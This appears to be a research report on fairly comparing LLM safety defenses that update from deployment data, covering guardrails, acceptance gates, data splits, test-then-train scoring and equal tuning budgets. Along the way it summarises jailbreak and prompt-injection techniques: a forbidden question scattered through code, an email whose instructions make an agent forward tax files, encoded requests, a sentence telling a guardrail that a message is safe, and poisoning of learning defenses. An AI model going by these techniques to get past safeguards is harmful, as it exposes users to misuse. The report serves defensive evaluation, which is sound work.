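# Fair comparison of safety defenses that learn from their own deployment data

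## Defenses that keep learning after release, and what a comparison must hold equal

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. Developers train LLMs to refuse dangerous requests, then put further defenses around them because attackers keep finding ways past the training. Many of these defenses are frozen, meaning they stay as they were at release until engineers replace them. A learning defense collects data while in use, especially attacks that got through, and uses it to change its weights, rules, prompts or memory. The usual benchmark table does not provide a fair way to compare two learning defenses, or a learning defense with a frozen one.

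### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and guardrails

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model's safeguards fail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that got past an earlier defense at the AI company Anthropic. The attacker scattered a forbidden question through a computer program, a word or two in each function, and asked the model to put the words together and answer.

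Prompt injection works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as any attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. The victim is often the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker sends a user an email containing instructions to forward the user's tax documents. When the user asks an AI agent to summarize unread mail, the agent reads the instructions and follows them.

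A guardrail is a classifier, often a small language model, that is separate from the main model. It inspects each prompt, and sometimes the draft reply, and blocks or rewrites what breaks the rules. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptiveGuard*, developers can change a guardrail without retraining the main model. This makes guardrails a natural place for frequent updates.

Guardrails need updates after release. Yang and colleagues gave 100 unsafe prompts to Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, and it caught 72% of them. When they disguised the same prompts, detection fell to 50% for prompts wrapped in a role-play template, 20% for prompts buried in code and 12% for prompts in Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten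 guardrails and found that the one with the best overall accuracy scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. Whole products are vulnerable too. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research organization FAR.AI, multiple frontier models still fall short of a minimal standard of protection against jailbreaks that anyone can readily find.

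### The update loop

The loop begins when an attack gets through and is reported by a user, by a tester whom the developer pays to attack the system, or by a program. OpenAI, for instance, trained an LLM to search for prompt injections against its own browser agent before outsiders find them.

The next step is to label the data. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber does this for the guardrail on its customer-facing agents. A stronger model judges each sampled conversation without seeing what the guardrail decided. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because an attack that fooled both would otherwise go undetected.

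A single attack provides little training data, so many systems have a language model write variants of it, a step that *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls jailbreak proliferation. Developers also mix in harmless requests so that the updated defense does not learn to block everything that superficially resembles an attack.

The system uses this material to build a candidate, a possible new version of the defense. At Uber, the candidate is a revised list of the kinds of request an agent should accept or refuse. The program that proposes the revision cannot approve it, and cannot change labels or the version in use.

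The candidate must then pass a test, called the acceptance gate, before it replaces the current version. Uber's gate sets minimum standards for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and applies them to three pools of examples: clear-cut cases, difficult attacks and samples of real traffic. These pools form the gate set, which Uber keeps separate from the examples that prompted the change. Near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign stay on the same side of this split, because a candidate could otherwise pass by memorizing the examples that prompted the change. Other gates are simpler. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a minimum score on the new threat and a limited loss on old ones before the security company Sangfor's guardrail changes.

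If a candidate fails, the current version stays in place. At Uber, a candidate that passes goes to a human reviewer and then into shadow mode, where its decisions on real traffic don't affect anyone. It then handles a limited part of the live traffic, and finally all of it. Attackers now face a new version, and some of what they send it will become training data for the next round. They can therefore also attack by poisoning, which means supplying data that makes a defense learn the wrong thing. Partly for this reason, Uber limits how many examples any one source can contribute.

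Learning defenses differ in the part that changes:

- Classifier weights, the numbers that training adjusts: AdaptiveGuard retrains a small share of its guardrail's weights on prompts unlike those it has seen before.
- Rules: Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, has an LLM write a new filter, such as a text pattern to block, after each harmful reply that the system detects.
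- Prompts: Uber leaves its classifier's weights alone and edits the lists of permitted and forbidden requests that the classifier reads along with each message.
- Stored memory: Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, keep a library of lessons from past failures and put the most relevant few in front of the model at each new request.

A per-input adaptive defense runs an optimization on each input but keeps nothing for the next one, so it is not a learning defense in this sense. How much time and computing an update takes depends on which part of the defense changes. Slater's system writes a rule in about two seconds, while retraining a classifier can occupy a cluster of machines for hours, so allowing each defense one update would be a poor way to equalize effort.

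### Measuring a defense

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the defense blocks. Most classifiers give each request a suspicion score and block those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The threshold determines the defense's operating point, the trade-off it makes between the two error rates.

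Here is an invented example with 500 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests.

| Version | Threshold | Attacks that succeed | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.9 | 150 | 30% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Old | 0.5 | 50 | 10% | 100 | 1% |
| Old | 0.3 | 20 | 4% | 500 | 5% |
| New | 0.5 | 20 | 4% | 500 | 5% |

The old version does exactly as well at a threshold of 0.3 as the updated version does at 0.5, where the update appears to have cut successful attacks by more than half. The update has only made the defense more likely to flag requests from attackers and ordinary users alike, which an engineer could have done by lowering the threshold. A real improvement would be something like 4% attack success at the old false-alarm rate of 1%. To compare an older pair of classifiers fairly with a newer design, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds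 of both systems so that each refuses 0.1% of the requests in the same public collection of chatbot conversations.

Differences in the model behind the guardrail, or in how messages are labeled, can spoil even a matched comparison. Attack success depends on both the guardrail and the model, since the model may refuse an attack that gets past the guardrail. Slater gave three models the same 520 harmful prompts, and the models' own refusal rates ranged from 14.8% to 83.7%. Labels can change the false-alarm rate even when the guardrail's decisions stay the same. Pal and colleagues included messages that combine a legitimate request with an illegitimate one, and their guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The false-alarm rate was 3.6% when they counted blocking such a message as correct and 17.1% when they counted it as an error.

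### Why the usual table misleads

Slater's results are a good test case because the paper gives enough detail to break them down. Its summary table compares Llama Guard 4, a frozen classifier, with the self-improving system. Llama Guard 4 has an attack success rate of 7.88% and a false-alarm rate of 43.08%, while the self-improving system has rates of 0.27% and 4.38%, so learning seems to give better results on both measures.

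The self-improving system has two layers. The learned rules screen prompts, and then GPT-4o, a large commercial model, checks every reply before the user sees it. GPT-4o was in place from the first prompt and does not learn. Slater attributes the low attack success rate mainly to this checker and says the rate would stay low with the rules switched off. In a separate test, Slater froze the rules after 260 prompts and tried them on 260 new ones. The rules alone stopped 68.5% and missed 31.5%, about four times Llama Guard 4's miss rate, with false alarms on at most 2.31% of harmless prompts. The operating points are too far apart for these figures to show whether the learned rules beat the frozen classifier. The table also compares a system that reads replies with one that judged only prompts, a difference that has little to do with learning.

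Even without such a mismatch, a single table row describes a learning defense poorly, because the defense changes as it learns and any score belongs to one version with one history. Le and colleagues ran an automated attacker against their system and, for comparison, stopped all writing to its memory after the first 100 target behaviors. Over the whole run, the attacker succeeded on 23.4% of behaviors with no defense, 13.4% with memory writing stopped and 9.4% with learning left on, so the same method produced two different scores. Reusing old results also calls for caution because, according to the UK government's *AI Insights* (2026), tests and guardrails rarely transfer fully from one model version to the next.

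What a defense learns also depends on what it has already blocked. In Slater's system, only prompts that pass the rules get a reply, and only a harmful reply leads to a new rule. If an early rule is too broad, the harmless requests it blocks get no reply, so the system gets no evidence that the rule is wrong unless a human operator happens to look. Two procedures that start out identical will therefore collect different data from the first decision on which they differ. The operator also cannot identify the errors afterwards from the traffic alone. Pal and colleagues stress that block rates, and disagreements between an old and a new version, are not error rates until someone has established the right answers.

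Defenses can also differ in which attacks they have already seen. Le and colleagues start their system with an empty memory on each benchmark and let it learn from that benchmark's sequence of attacks, while the four rival defenses run as released. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, attackers succeed 0.42% of the time against the learning system and 3.7% against the best rival. Each attack can influence only later episodes, so the system never learns from an item before being tested on it. By the end, however, it has learned from earlier attacks in the same benchmark, probably including many from the same attack families (groups that share one technique), and the rivals have not. Some of the gap may come from a better method and some from more relevant data, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

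Finally, attackers adapt. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Le and colleagues found that adding Llama Guard 3 to one agent cut the success rate of prewritten attacks from 25.55% to 8.16%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack program that keeps revising its prompts based on how the defended system responds, the same guardrail cut the success rate only from 98.0% to 97.9%.

### Replay tests, re-attack tests and the question to ask

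One of the two ways to test defenses against attackers who adapt is a replay test. The tester records a deployment stream, the ordered sequence of requests, attacks and feedback that a defense receives while deployed, and feeds it to every defense being compared. All of them get the same information in the same order, and others can easily repeat the test. But people aimed the recorded attacks at whatever defense was running at the time, and those attacks don't change in response to the defense being tested. The test can therefore show how well a defense learns from known attacks, but not much about what a determined attacker would do next.

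In a re-attack test, a new attacker with a fixed budget tries to break the updated version itself. This is closer to the real danger, but it costs more and gives noisier results. Cunningham and colleagues had human attackers send 695,000 queries to their older system and 226,000 to the newer one. Because the campaigns differed in size, they compared serious vulnerabilities per query. The attackers found 13 in the first campaign and 2 in the second, or roughly 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand queries. The newer system's rate was about half the older one's, but the difference could be due to chance. If both systems were equally strong and each discovery were independent, the smaller campaign would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four.

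Both tests are meant to show which update procedure leaves the system safer, given the same starting point, information and effort, and the same burden on ordinary users. Let $v_0$ be the starting version, $D$ the available data and $B$ the tuning budget, meaning all the resources used for choosing and improving a method. An update procedure $U$ turns these into a final version $U(v_0, D, B)$. The tester sets each final version's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, then compares how often attackers with equal budgets succeed.

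The same scheme covers a frozen defense, which uses all of $B$ before release and ignores later data. If a learning defense beats it, the extra data alone may explain the advantage. A useful third competitor is therefore a defense retrained once on all of $D$ and then frozen, since it has the same information but does not update continually.

A fair comparison has four requirements:

1. Every method, including the frozen ones, gets an equal tuning budget, counted in trials, computation, labeled examples and human hours.
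2. All methods share the same data splits: one pool to learn from, one gate set, and one final test set that no update, tuning choice or gate decision has used.
3. Attackers respond to updates, with a fresh attacker on a fixed budget for each version under test.
4. The developers publish a record of rejected candidates, so that readers can see how many versions they tried before arriving at the one they report.

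## Learning defenses tested on recorded attacks

Several research groups have used replay tests to measure how well defenses learn from attacks. The design of each experiment determines how well a reader can tell whether a good result came from the update method, familiar test attacks, or extra data.

### One example per attack strategy

In 2024, Peng and colleagues released RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that measures how well a defense blocks a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. It covers six attack strategies:

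- PAIR: a language model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies.
- ReNeLLM: the attacker hides the request inside another task, such as completing a table.
- Skeleton Key: the attacker asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing.
- Many-shot jailbreaking: the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers.
- Crescendo: the attacker leads a conversation toward a forbidden topic over several turns.
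- Cipher: the attacker encodes the request.

The researchers ran all six defenses on three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful behaviors. The defenses learned from examples in the first set. The second set tested them on new attacks of the same form, and the third tested them on a variant they had not seen. For Cipher, the defenses learned from the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes and were then tested on Morse code.

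Peng and colleagues compared five update methods. The first fine-tuned the guardrail, Llama Guard 2, on the attacks. The second added the five most similar known attacks to the guardrail's input alongside each new prompt. The third used a language model to write text patterns to block. The fourth trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts, and the fifth appended a protective instruction to what the user wrote. All five started from the same observed attacks and the same synthetic variants, up to 1,000 per strategy. The results were averaged over three main models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

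After one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut attack success by 99.6% on the familiar forms and by 93.6% on the variants. That left about 0.4% and 6.4% of the original successes, a sixteenfold difference. The variants used strategies the defenses had already been exposed to, so these figures don't measure how well the methods would work against an entirely new strategy.

Peng and colleagues did not compare the methods at matched operating points. They reset the blocking threshold only for the fine-tuned guardrail, choosing a value that kept the refusal rate on the training data the same as before the update. All five methods refused more harmless requests than the original system did. The increase was small for the fine-tuned guardrail, so extra false alarms do not explain its lead. Some of the lead may come from familiarity with the data, because the harmless prompts for training and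 testing both came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning partly fitted the guardrail to WildChat.

The ranking also depended on the amount of synthetic data. Without any variants, attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guardrail 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets, and the protective instruction did better. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the fine-tuned guardrail's rate fell to about 1.3% and it ranked first, while the protective instruction barely improved. When there were fewer variants, the researchers repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from more varied data rather than longer training.

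### AdaptiveGuard and Llama Guard under the same updates

Yang and colleagues measured how quickly guardrails learn. They built AdaptiveGuard from GPT-2, a small language model, and gave it a detector for prompts unlike its training data. They compared it with two sizes of Llama Guard 3. All the guardrails learned through LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

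The experiment tested guardrails against ten attack families, one at a time, and reset every guardrail before each family. Each family had 50 prompts for testing and roughly as many for learning. A guardrail classified one learning prompt, trained on it, and was then tested again on the 50 test prompts. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its optimal detection rate, and Llama Guard needed a median of 4 (range 4 to 44).

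All the models were updated by the same procedure, but AdaptiveGuard had already trained on 17,176 prompts from JailbreakV-28k, a general collection of jailbreaks, while the Llama Guard models started from their released versions. The extra training taught AdaptiveGuard to separate those prompts from ordinary ones, though not to label them unsafe, and this could still help it learn related attacks faster. The ten test families include widely copied templates such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), and the researchers do not mention removing those families from JailbreakV-28k when they describe how they prepared the data. AdaptiveGuard may therefore have seen similar attacks before the test, which could partly explain the difference of two updates. Training Llama Guard on the same 17,176 prompts, or removing related templates from them, would help test this explanation.

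AdaptiveGuard's detector also helped select the attacks used to test it. The researchers created 1,050 jailbreaks and kept the 992 that the detector had flagged as unusual. In deployment, AdaptiveGuard would never have learned from the other 58, because only flagged prompts trigger an update. The test therefore excludes the cases in which its data collection fails.

All the update prompts were attacks, so a guardrail could have improved just by blocking more prompts. To check for this, Yang and colleagues also tested 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe and 314 safe. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the guardrail flags. AdaptiveGuard's median was 85% and the larger Llama Guard's was 80%. These prompts came from the same dataset family as AdaptiveGuard's training data, which gave it an advantage.

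The F1 score is hard to interpret because most of the test prompts are unsafe. If unsafe prompts count as the positive class, as is usual, a guardrail that blocked all 954 prompts would catch every unsafe one and be right 67% of the time, which gives an F1 score of about 80%. When the researchers retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it caught every jailbreak and its F1 score settled at 80%. These measures don't rule out that this version was blocking nearly everything. A better test would include harmless requests written in Base64 or wrapped in a role-play template, since a guardrail that has seen only attacks in those formats is most likely to block harmless requests that use them.

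In a separate run, a single AdaptiveGuard learned all ten families in sequence without a reset. After learning each family, it caught 100% of that family's test prompts. The researchers did not retest the earlier families at the end, so the run provides little evidence about whether later updates made the guardrail forget them.

### How much does continued learning add?

Le and colleagues tested Self-Evolving Defense with prewritten attacks and attack programs that react. After each task, a language model acting as judge reads the full transcript, and each harmful outcome becomes a lesson for later tasks. The judge doesn't see the benchmark's labels or expected answers, so the defense cannot learn from them. The defenses it was compared with do not learn during the benchmark.

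For the reactive tests, the researchers used two attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, the second of which conducts jailbreaks over several turns. Each program had a fixed number of queries per harmful behavior. The table gives the attack success rates on HarmBench. The best rival in the first row was DRIFT, a defense built mainly against prompt injection. In the other rows, it was SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a fixed memory.

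| Main model | Attack | No defense | Best rival | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

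The learning defense performs best in every row, but its lead ranges from 62 percentage points to less than 2. HarmBench has 320 test behaviors, so a lead of 1.8 points is about six behaviors. The size of the lead clearly depends on the main model, and a paper that tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have made the defense look much stronger.

The paper's best control separates the effect of what the defense learned early from that of what it learned later. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, one arm stopped writing to memory after 100 behaviors, with X-Teaming as the attacker and GLM-5.2 as the main model. Attack success was 23.4% with no defense, 13.4% with the frozen memory, and 9.4% with continued learning. The frozen memory therefore accounts for 10.0 of the 14.0 percentage points removed (71%), and continued learning for the other 4.0.

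These percentages match 75, 43 and 30 successes out of 320 behaviors. If the run covered all 320, continued learning prevented 13 more successes than the frozen memory. The two arms followed the same procedure for the first 100 behaviors, so the benefit of continued learning comes from the remaining 220, where 13 fewer successes would be a reduction of about 5.9 percentage points. This estimate is more useful than the difference over all 320 to an operator deciding whether to leave learning on, but it comes from one run of each arm and could change with another.

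This control is close to the third competitor proposed in the previous section, a defense that learns once from relevant data and then stays fixed. In this experiment, most of the benefit came from having that data at all. Giving SafeHarbor the same first 100 behaviors would be informative, because its fixed memory contained nothing from this stream.

Continued learning also reduced accuracy on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step misuse. Accuracy was 66.9% without any memory, 64.7% with a frozen memory built from attacks, and 63.1% when the memory kept changing during the harmless tasks. Some of those tasks include steps that look harmful in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting lessons blocked similar legitimate tasks.

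Learning also takes computation. Le and colleagues report that their defense used the fewest tokens per task in a comparison on coding tasks, but their count leaves out the learning loop. On those tasks, the judge read 1,424 transcripts, and the system wrote lessons from the 96 that the judge found harmful. A comparison with equal tuning budgets would count this computation.

### Pre-filled memories and frozen guards

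*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense that compares prompts with stored jailbreaks and with summaries of research papers about them. With ChatGLM3-6B as the main model, the defense detected 93.9% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. But before the test, the researchers had stored about 2,400 prompts and summaries of 30 papers. The prompts included examples of PAIR and of GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters to a request. Both attacks also appear in the test, and the summaries cover the papers that introduced them.

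Llama Guard ran at its default settings and had no access to this store. It also blocked only 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for GuardrailAgent. The headline comparison therefore mixes the effect of the defense's design with the effects of extra data about the tested attacks and a different operating point.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about learning. Chang and colleagues started with an empty store and let the defense add a prompt only when its output checker caught an attack that its input checker had missed. Averaged over three runs, the input detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. The defense quickly learned to detect attacks that reuse a fixed template, but did much worse on PAIR and on TAP, a related attack that also keeps rewriting its prompts.

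*EvoDefense* (2026) describes a guardrail that learns from a growing library of past defenses. For the test, Li, Hou and colleagues froze the guardrail and did not let it use the library. It could still revise its instructions for a single request, which makes it a per-input adaptive defense in this report's terms. However, the main results allow only one round, so this revision could not help. The low attack success rates in the paper are evidence that the training procedure works, but they do not show that the system improves during deployment.

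Slater ran a system that learned during the test, and repeated the run five times. The overall attack success rate varied little, averaging 0.27% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. As explained earlier, a fixed output checker accounts for most of that result. The learned part produced an average of 240 rules over 520 prompts, or nearly one for every two. Many of those rules probably covered few attacks beyond the one that led to them, but together the rules stopped about two-thirds of new prompts in the held-out test.

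### Dividing the data

Competing methods should share the initial training data used to build the starting version, as well as the three pools listed earlier (the update stream, the gate set and the final test set). Researchers should list any earlier exposure each method had to the test attacks, including through synthetic data and documents in a stored memory. They should also set thresholds on the gate set.

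AdaptiveGuard and Self-Evolving Defense deploy each update without an acceptance gate, so their experiments needed no gate set. A gate set could have helped in RapidResponseBench, where Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned guardrail's threshold on data it had just trained on. Models are usually more accurate on such data than on new requests, so a separate gate set would give a better estimate of the refusal rate, at least until repeated use made it less reliable.

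The next decision is how to split the recorded attacks. Splitting by prompt can put prompts from one attack family in both the training and test sets, as in the AdaptiveGuard experiment. That experiment used a different unsafe request for each jailbreak, so the guardrail could not memorize the requests. It could still learn the family's template, and for some families two examples were enough.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the claim. Measuring how fast a guardrail can block a known template requires new prompts that use the same template, but a developer who claims that the guardrail will cope with future attacks needs to hold out whole attack families. With six families, the tester can let each defense learn from five and test it on the sixth, repeating this until every family has been held out once.

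Li and colleagues offer a partial example. They trained their guardrail on GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, using 80 behaviors, and tested it on 320 other behaviors with those two attacks and three more. On Qwen-7B, the guardrail reduced attack success from 59.1% to 2.5% for GCG, which it had seen in training, and from 41.9% to 8.1% for PAIR, which it had not. But AutoDAN, an older attack that evolves its prompts from existing jailbreaks, was also absent from training, and its success fell from 50.9% to 0.6%. Some attacks are easier to recognize than others, so separate results for each family are more informative than one average over seen and unseen families.

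Grouping attacks into families also requires judgment. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to refine a prompt over many attempts, and Chang and colleagues found both hard to learn for that reason. If a defense has learned from PAIR, calling TAP an unseen family would overstate how new TAP is to it. Testers should therefore decide on the grouping before they see any results.

Near-duplicates can undermine either kind of split. Two attacks may differ by only a few words and still count as separate items, and two harmful behaviors may amount to the same request. The examples that Peng and colleagues print include two behaviors that are both requests for instructions on making a bomb from common household items. A random split could put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

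To find near-duplicate attacks, a tester can decode any encoded text, remove known templates, and compare the wording and meaning of what remains. The tester then puts each group of close matches into a single pool, along with every synthetic variant written from its members. This matters especially for defenses that store past attacks and block whatever resembles them, because those defenses handle near-duplicates best. In the GuardrailAgent experiment, prompts from AutoDAN looked different but carried almost the same instruction, and detection came close to 100% after a few examples.

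### Keeping the order of events

Random splits also let a defense train on data recorded after the attacks it is tested on. Malware researchers encountered this problem well before chatbot defenses existed. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) reexamined classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, some with published F1 scores as high as 0.99. It used about 129,000 apps collected over three years and found that earlier evaluations had inflated the results. One cause was that the training data included apps newer than those in the test, so a classifier could be trained on a malware family before that family would have appeared in deployment.

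Their remedy was to require every training example to be older than every test example. They also required harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can tell them apart by signs of their age. Both rules also apply to learning defenses. If the attacks in a stream date from 2026 and the harmless requests from 2023, a guardrail may learn to flag the names of new products because they appear only in the attacks.

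When a defense learns from data in date order, the attacks used to test it also need to change over time. Chang and colleagues added prompts and paper summaries to their defense in 30 steps, with the papers in order of publication, and measured detection on the same collection of attacks after every step. The GCG paper, from July 2023, is third in the list, so the defense already had information about GCG at most of the steps where it was tested on GCG. A time-ordered version would test each step only on attacks that appeared after the newest item the defense had stored.

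Language models make this harder, because the original training data of a model inside the defense may describe old attacks. A recent judge model that catches a jailbreak from 2023 may have memorized it from that data. Testers can report each model's training cutoff date and add some attacks from after that date.

### Test first, then train

When a defense learns throughout a stream, each item can serve as test material and then as training material, provided that the test comes first. This is test-then-train scoring. Let $x_t$ be item number $t$ in the stream and $v_{t-1}$ the version of the defense in service when it arrives. The tester records the outcome, and only then may the defense use the item and its feedback $f_t$ to produce the next version:

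$$v_t = u(v_{t-1}, x_t, f_t)$$

Here $u$ is a single step of the update procedure. If the defense does not update at that point, $v_t$ is the same as $v_{t-1}$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the positions of the attacks in the stream, and let $y_t(v_{t-1})$ equal 1 if attack $t$ succeeds against the current version and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate over the stream is then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} y_t(v_{t-1}).$$

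The false-alarm rate is the same calculation on the harmless items, counting those the defense blocks. The formula also covers a frozen defense, for which $v_t = v_0$ throughout. Le and colleagues define their goal in nearly the same way, as minimizing the average number of attack successes over the stream while limiting how much the defense may reduce useful work.

The order of the stream alone can change this score. Suppose a defense cannot at first block two attack families, A and B. It retrains after every two items, and one example of a family in the training batch is enough for it to block that family from then on. The table shows three orders of the same six attacks.

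| Order | Attacks that succeed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B | items 1 and 2 | 2/6 = 33% |
| A A A B B B | items 1, 2 and 4 | 3/6 = 50% |
| A A B B A B | items 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4/6 = 67% |

In the first row, the first batch contains attacks from both families, so the defense blocks everything from item 3 on. In the last row, the first batch contains attacks only from A, so two attacks from B get through before the next retraining. The score is twice as high in the worst order as in the best, although the defense, the attacks and the final version are the same. A frozen defense with the same starting weakness would score 100% in every order.

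There are 20 ways to order three A's and three B's. Twelve of them give 33%, four give 50% and four give 67%, so a researcher who shuffles the stream will most likely get the most flattering result. Real attacks may arrive in clusters, as people copy a technique that has just begun to work. All defenses should therefore receive the attacks in the same order, which should be the original order if the records include dates. Without dates, testers can run several random orders and some clustered ones, and publish the range of results.

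The stream score includes the attacks that succeed while a defense is still learning. A final test set measures only the version left at the end, and would give the same result for all three rows of the table. Publishing both scores is useful because an operator who fears a single catastrophic answer needs to know about the attacks that succeeded early, while one deciding whether to adopt the finished version may care more about the final test.

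### What a recording leaves out

A replay test also needs a rule for what feedback each defense receives. Records from a real service contain replies only to the requests that the old defense let through, so they don't show what would have happened if a new defense had admitted a request that the old one blocked. The tester can label every item and give all defenses the same labels, which makes the comparison even. In service, though, a defense learns only from the failures that someone detects, so full labels may make learning look easier than it is.

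The more serious gap is that the recorded attacker never reacts to the defense. In RapidResponseBench, Llama Guard 2 initially blocked every many-shot jailbreak. Peng and colleagues got past it by adding a sentence to each example telling the guardrail that the message was safe. A real attacker would adapt in the same way, but the researchers did not look for another such sentence after the guardrail had learned from those prompts. They acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may design attacks around it. Such attackers might also try to poison the examples it learns from.

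Li and colleagues tested defenses against both recorded and live attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo. They first recorded its attacks on undefended models and replayed them against several defenses. On Qwen-7B, a frozen defense called Semantic Smooth, which checks whether the model's behavior stays consistent when the prompt is reworded, cut the success rate of the recorded attacks from 39.7% to 19.4%. They then let AutoDAN-Turbo attack the defended model directly, with up to 20 attempts per behavior. It succeeded on 30.5% of behaviors with no defense and 30.3% with Semantic Smooth, so the defense halved the success of recorded attacks but gave almost no protection against an attacker that could respond to it.

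## What happens when every method gets the same tuning effort

A comparison between two defenses can be unfair even when they share every data split, because developers may have tuned one much more than the other. A defense has many settings that affect its results, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of synthetic variants per attack, and the wording of a judge's instructions. Developers of a new method try many combinations and keep the ones that work, but they tend to run rival methods once, as released. For example, Chang and colleagues left Llama Guard at its default settings, and Le and colleagues ran four rival defenses as released.

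A new method can get more tuning than its rivals without any bad faith, since trying out settings is part of building a method. But the extra attempts raise its best score even when it is no better than its rivals.

### What extra trials are worth

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the best score a developer can expect from a given number of trials. Suppose the developer draws $n$ settings independently and at random from a fixed range, tests each on validation data (data set aside for making such choices), and keeps the best. Let $V$ be the score of one random setting. The best score is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all of them fall below $v$ gives the probability that the best score is exactly $v$. The expected best score is therefore

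$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big).$$

If trial scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 80 and 90, the best score from $n$ trials averages $80 + 10\,n/(n+1)$. That is 85 for one trial and 89 for nine. A developer who compared two copies of the same method, giving one copy nine trials and the other a single trial, would therefore find an average lead of 4 points. Ninety-nine trials raise the average best score only to 89.9, so against a method tuned that heavily, giving the rival nine trials instead of one would cut the false lead from 4.9 points to 0.9.

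Dodge and colleagues also found signs of uneven tuning in published work. In 2018, Khot and colleagues introduced a model called DGEM and compared it with three others on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Random search needed about 20 trials to match DGEM's published score, but only 2 to match that of the simplest of the other three. Every model did substantially better than its published score when given a large search budget, and the ranking of the models depended on the budget.

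Researchers know only the scores of the trials they ran. Dodge and colleagues put the observed shares into the formula, so someone who has run 50 trials can estimate what 10 would have achieved. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average because it effectively draws trials with replacement and can pick the same one twice. For example, if three trials scored 80, 85 and 90 and the budget is two, drawing with replacement gives an expected best score of 87.2. Averaging the best scores of the three possible pairs gives the unbiased estimate, 88.3.

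In a simulation with 25 recorded trials, Tang and colleagues found that the biased estimate ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher at budgets of 20 to 25. With 50 recorded trials and a budget of 20, nominal 95% intervals computed by resampling the trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Testers should run considerably more trials than the largest budget they want to make claims about.

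The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. An engineer or LLM agent who reads each result before choosing the next setting breaks that assumption. A tester then has to repeat the whole search several times to learn its average result. Equal tuning also does not remove the luck in the winning score, which is a separate problem of selection bias.

### Rankings that changed after retuning

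Machine learning researchers have rechecked several published rankings by giving every method the same tuning effort. The models in the older studies are now outdated, but the studies are still good examples of how to run such a check.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three language model designs. The LSTM dated from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and the NAS cell, a design found by automated search, were both from 2016 and had beaten earlier LSTM results. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate and five or six other settings for each model. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The retuned models have 24 million weights, and the previously published ones are similar in size.

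| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

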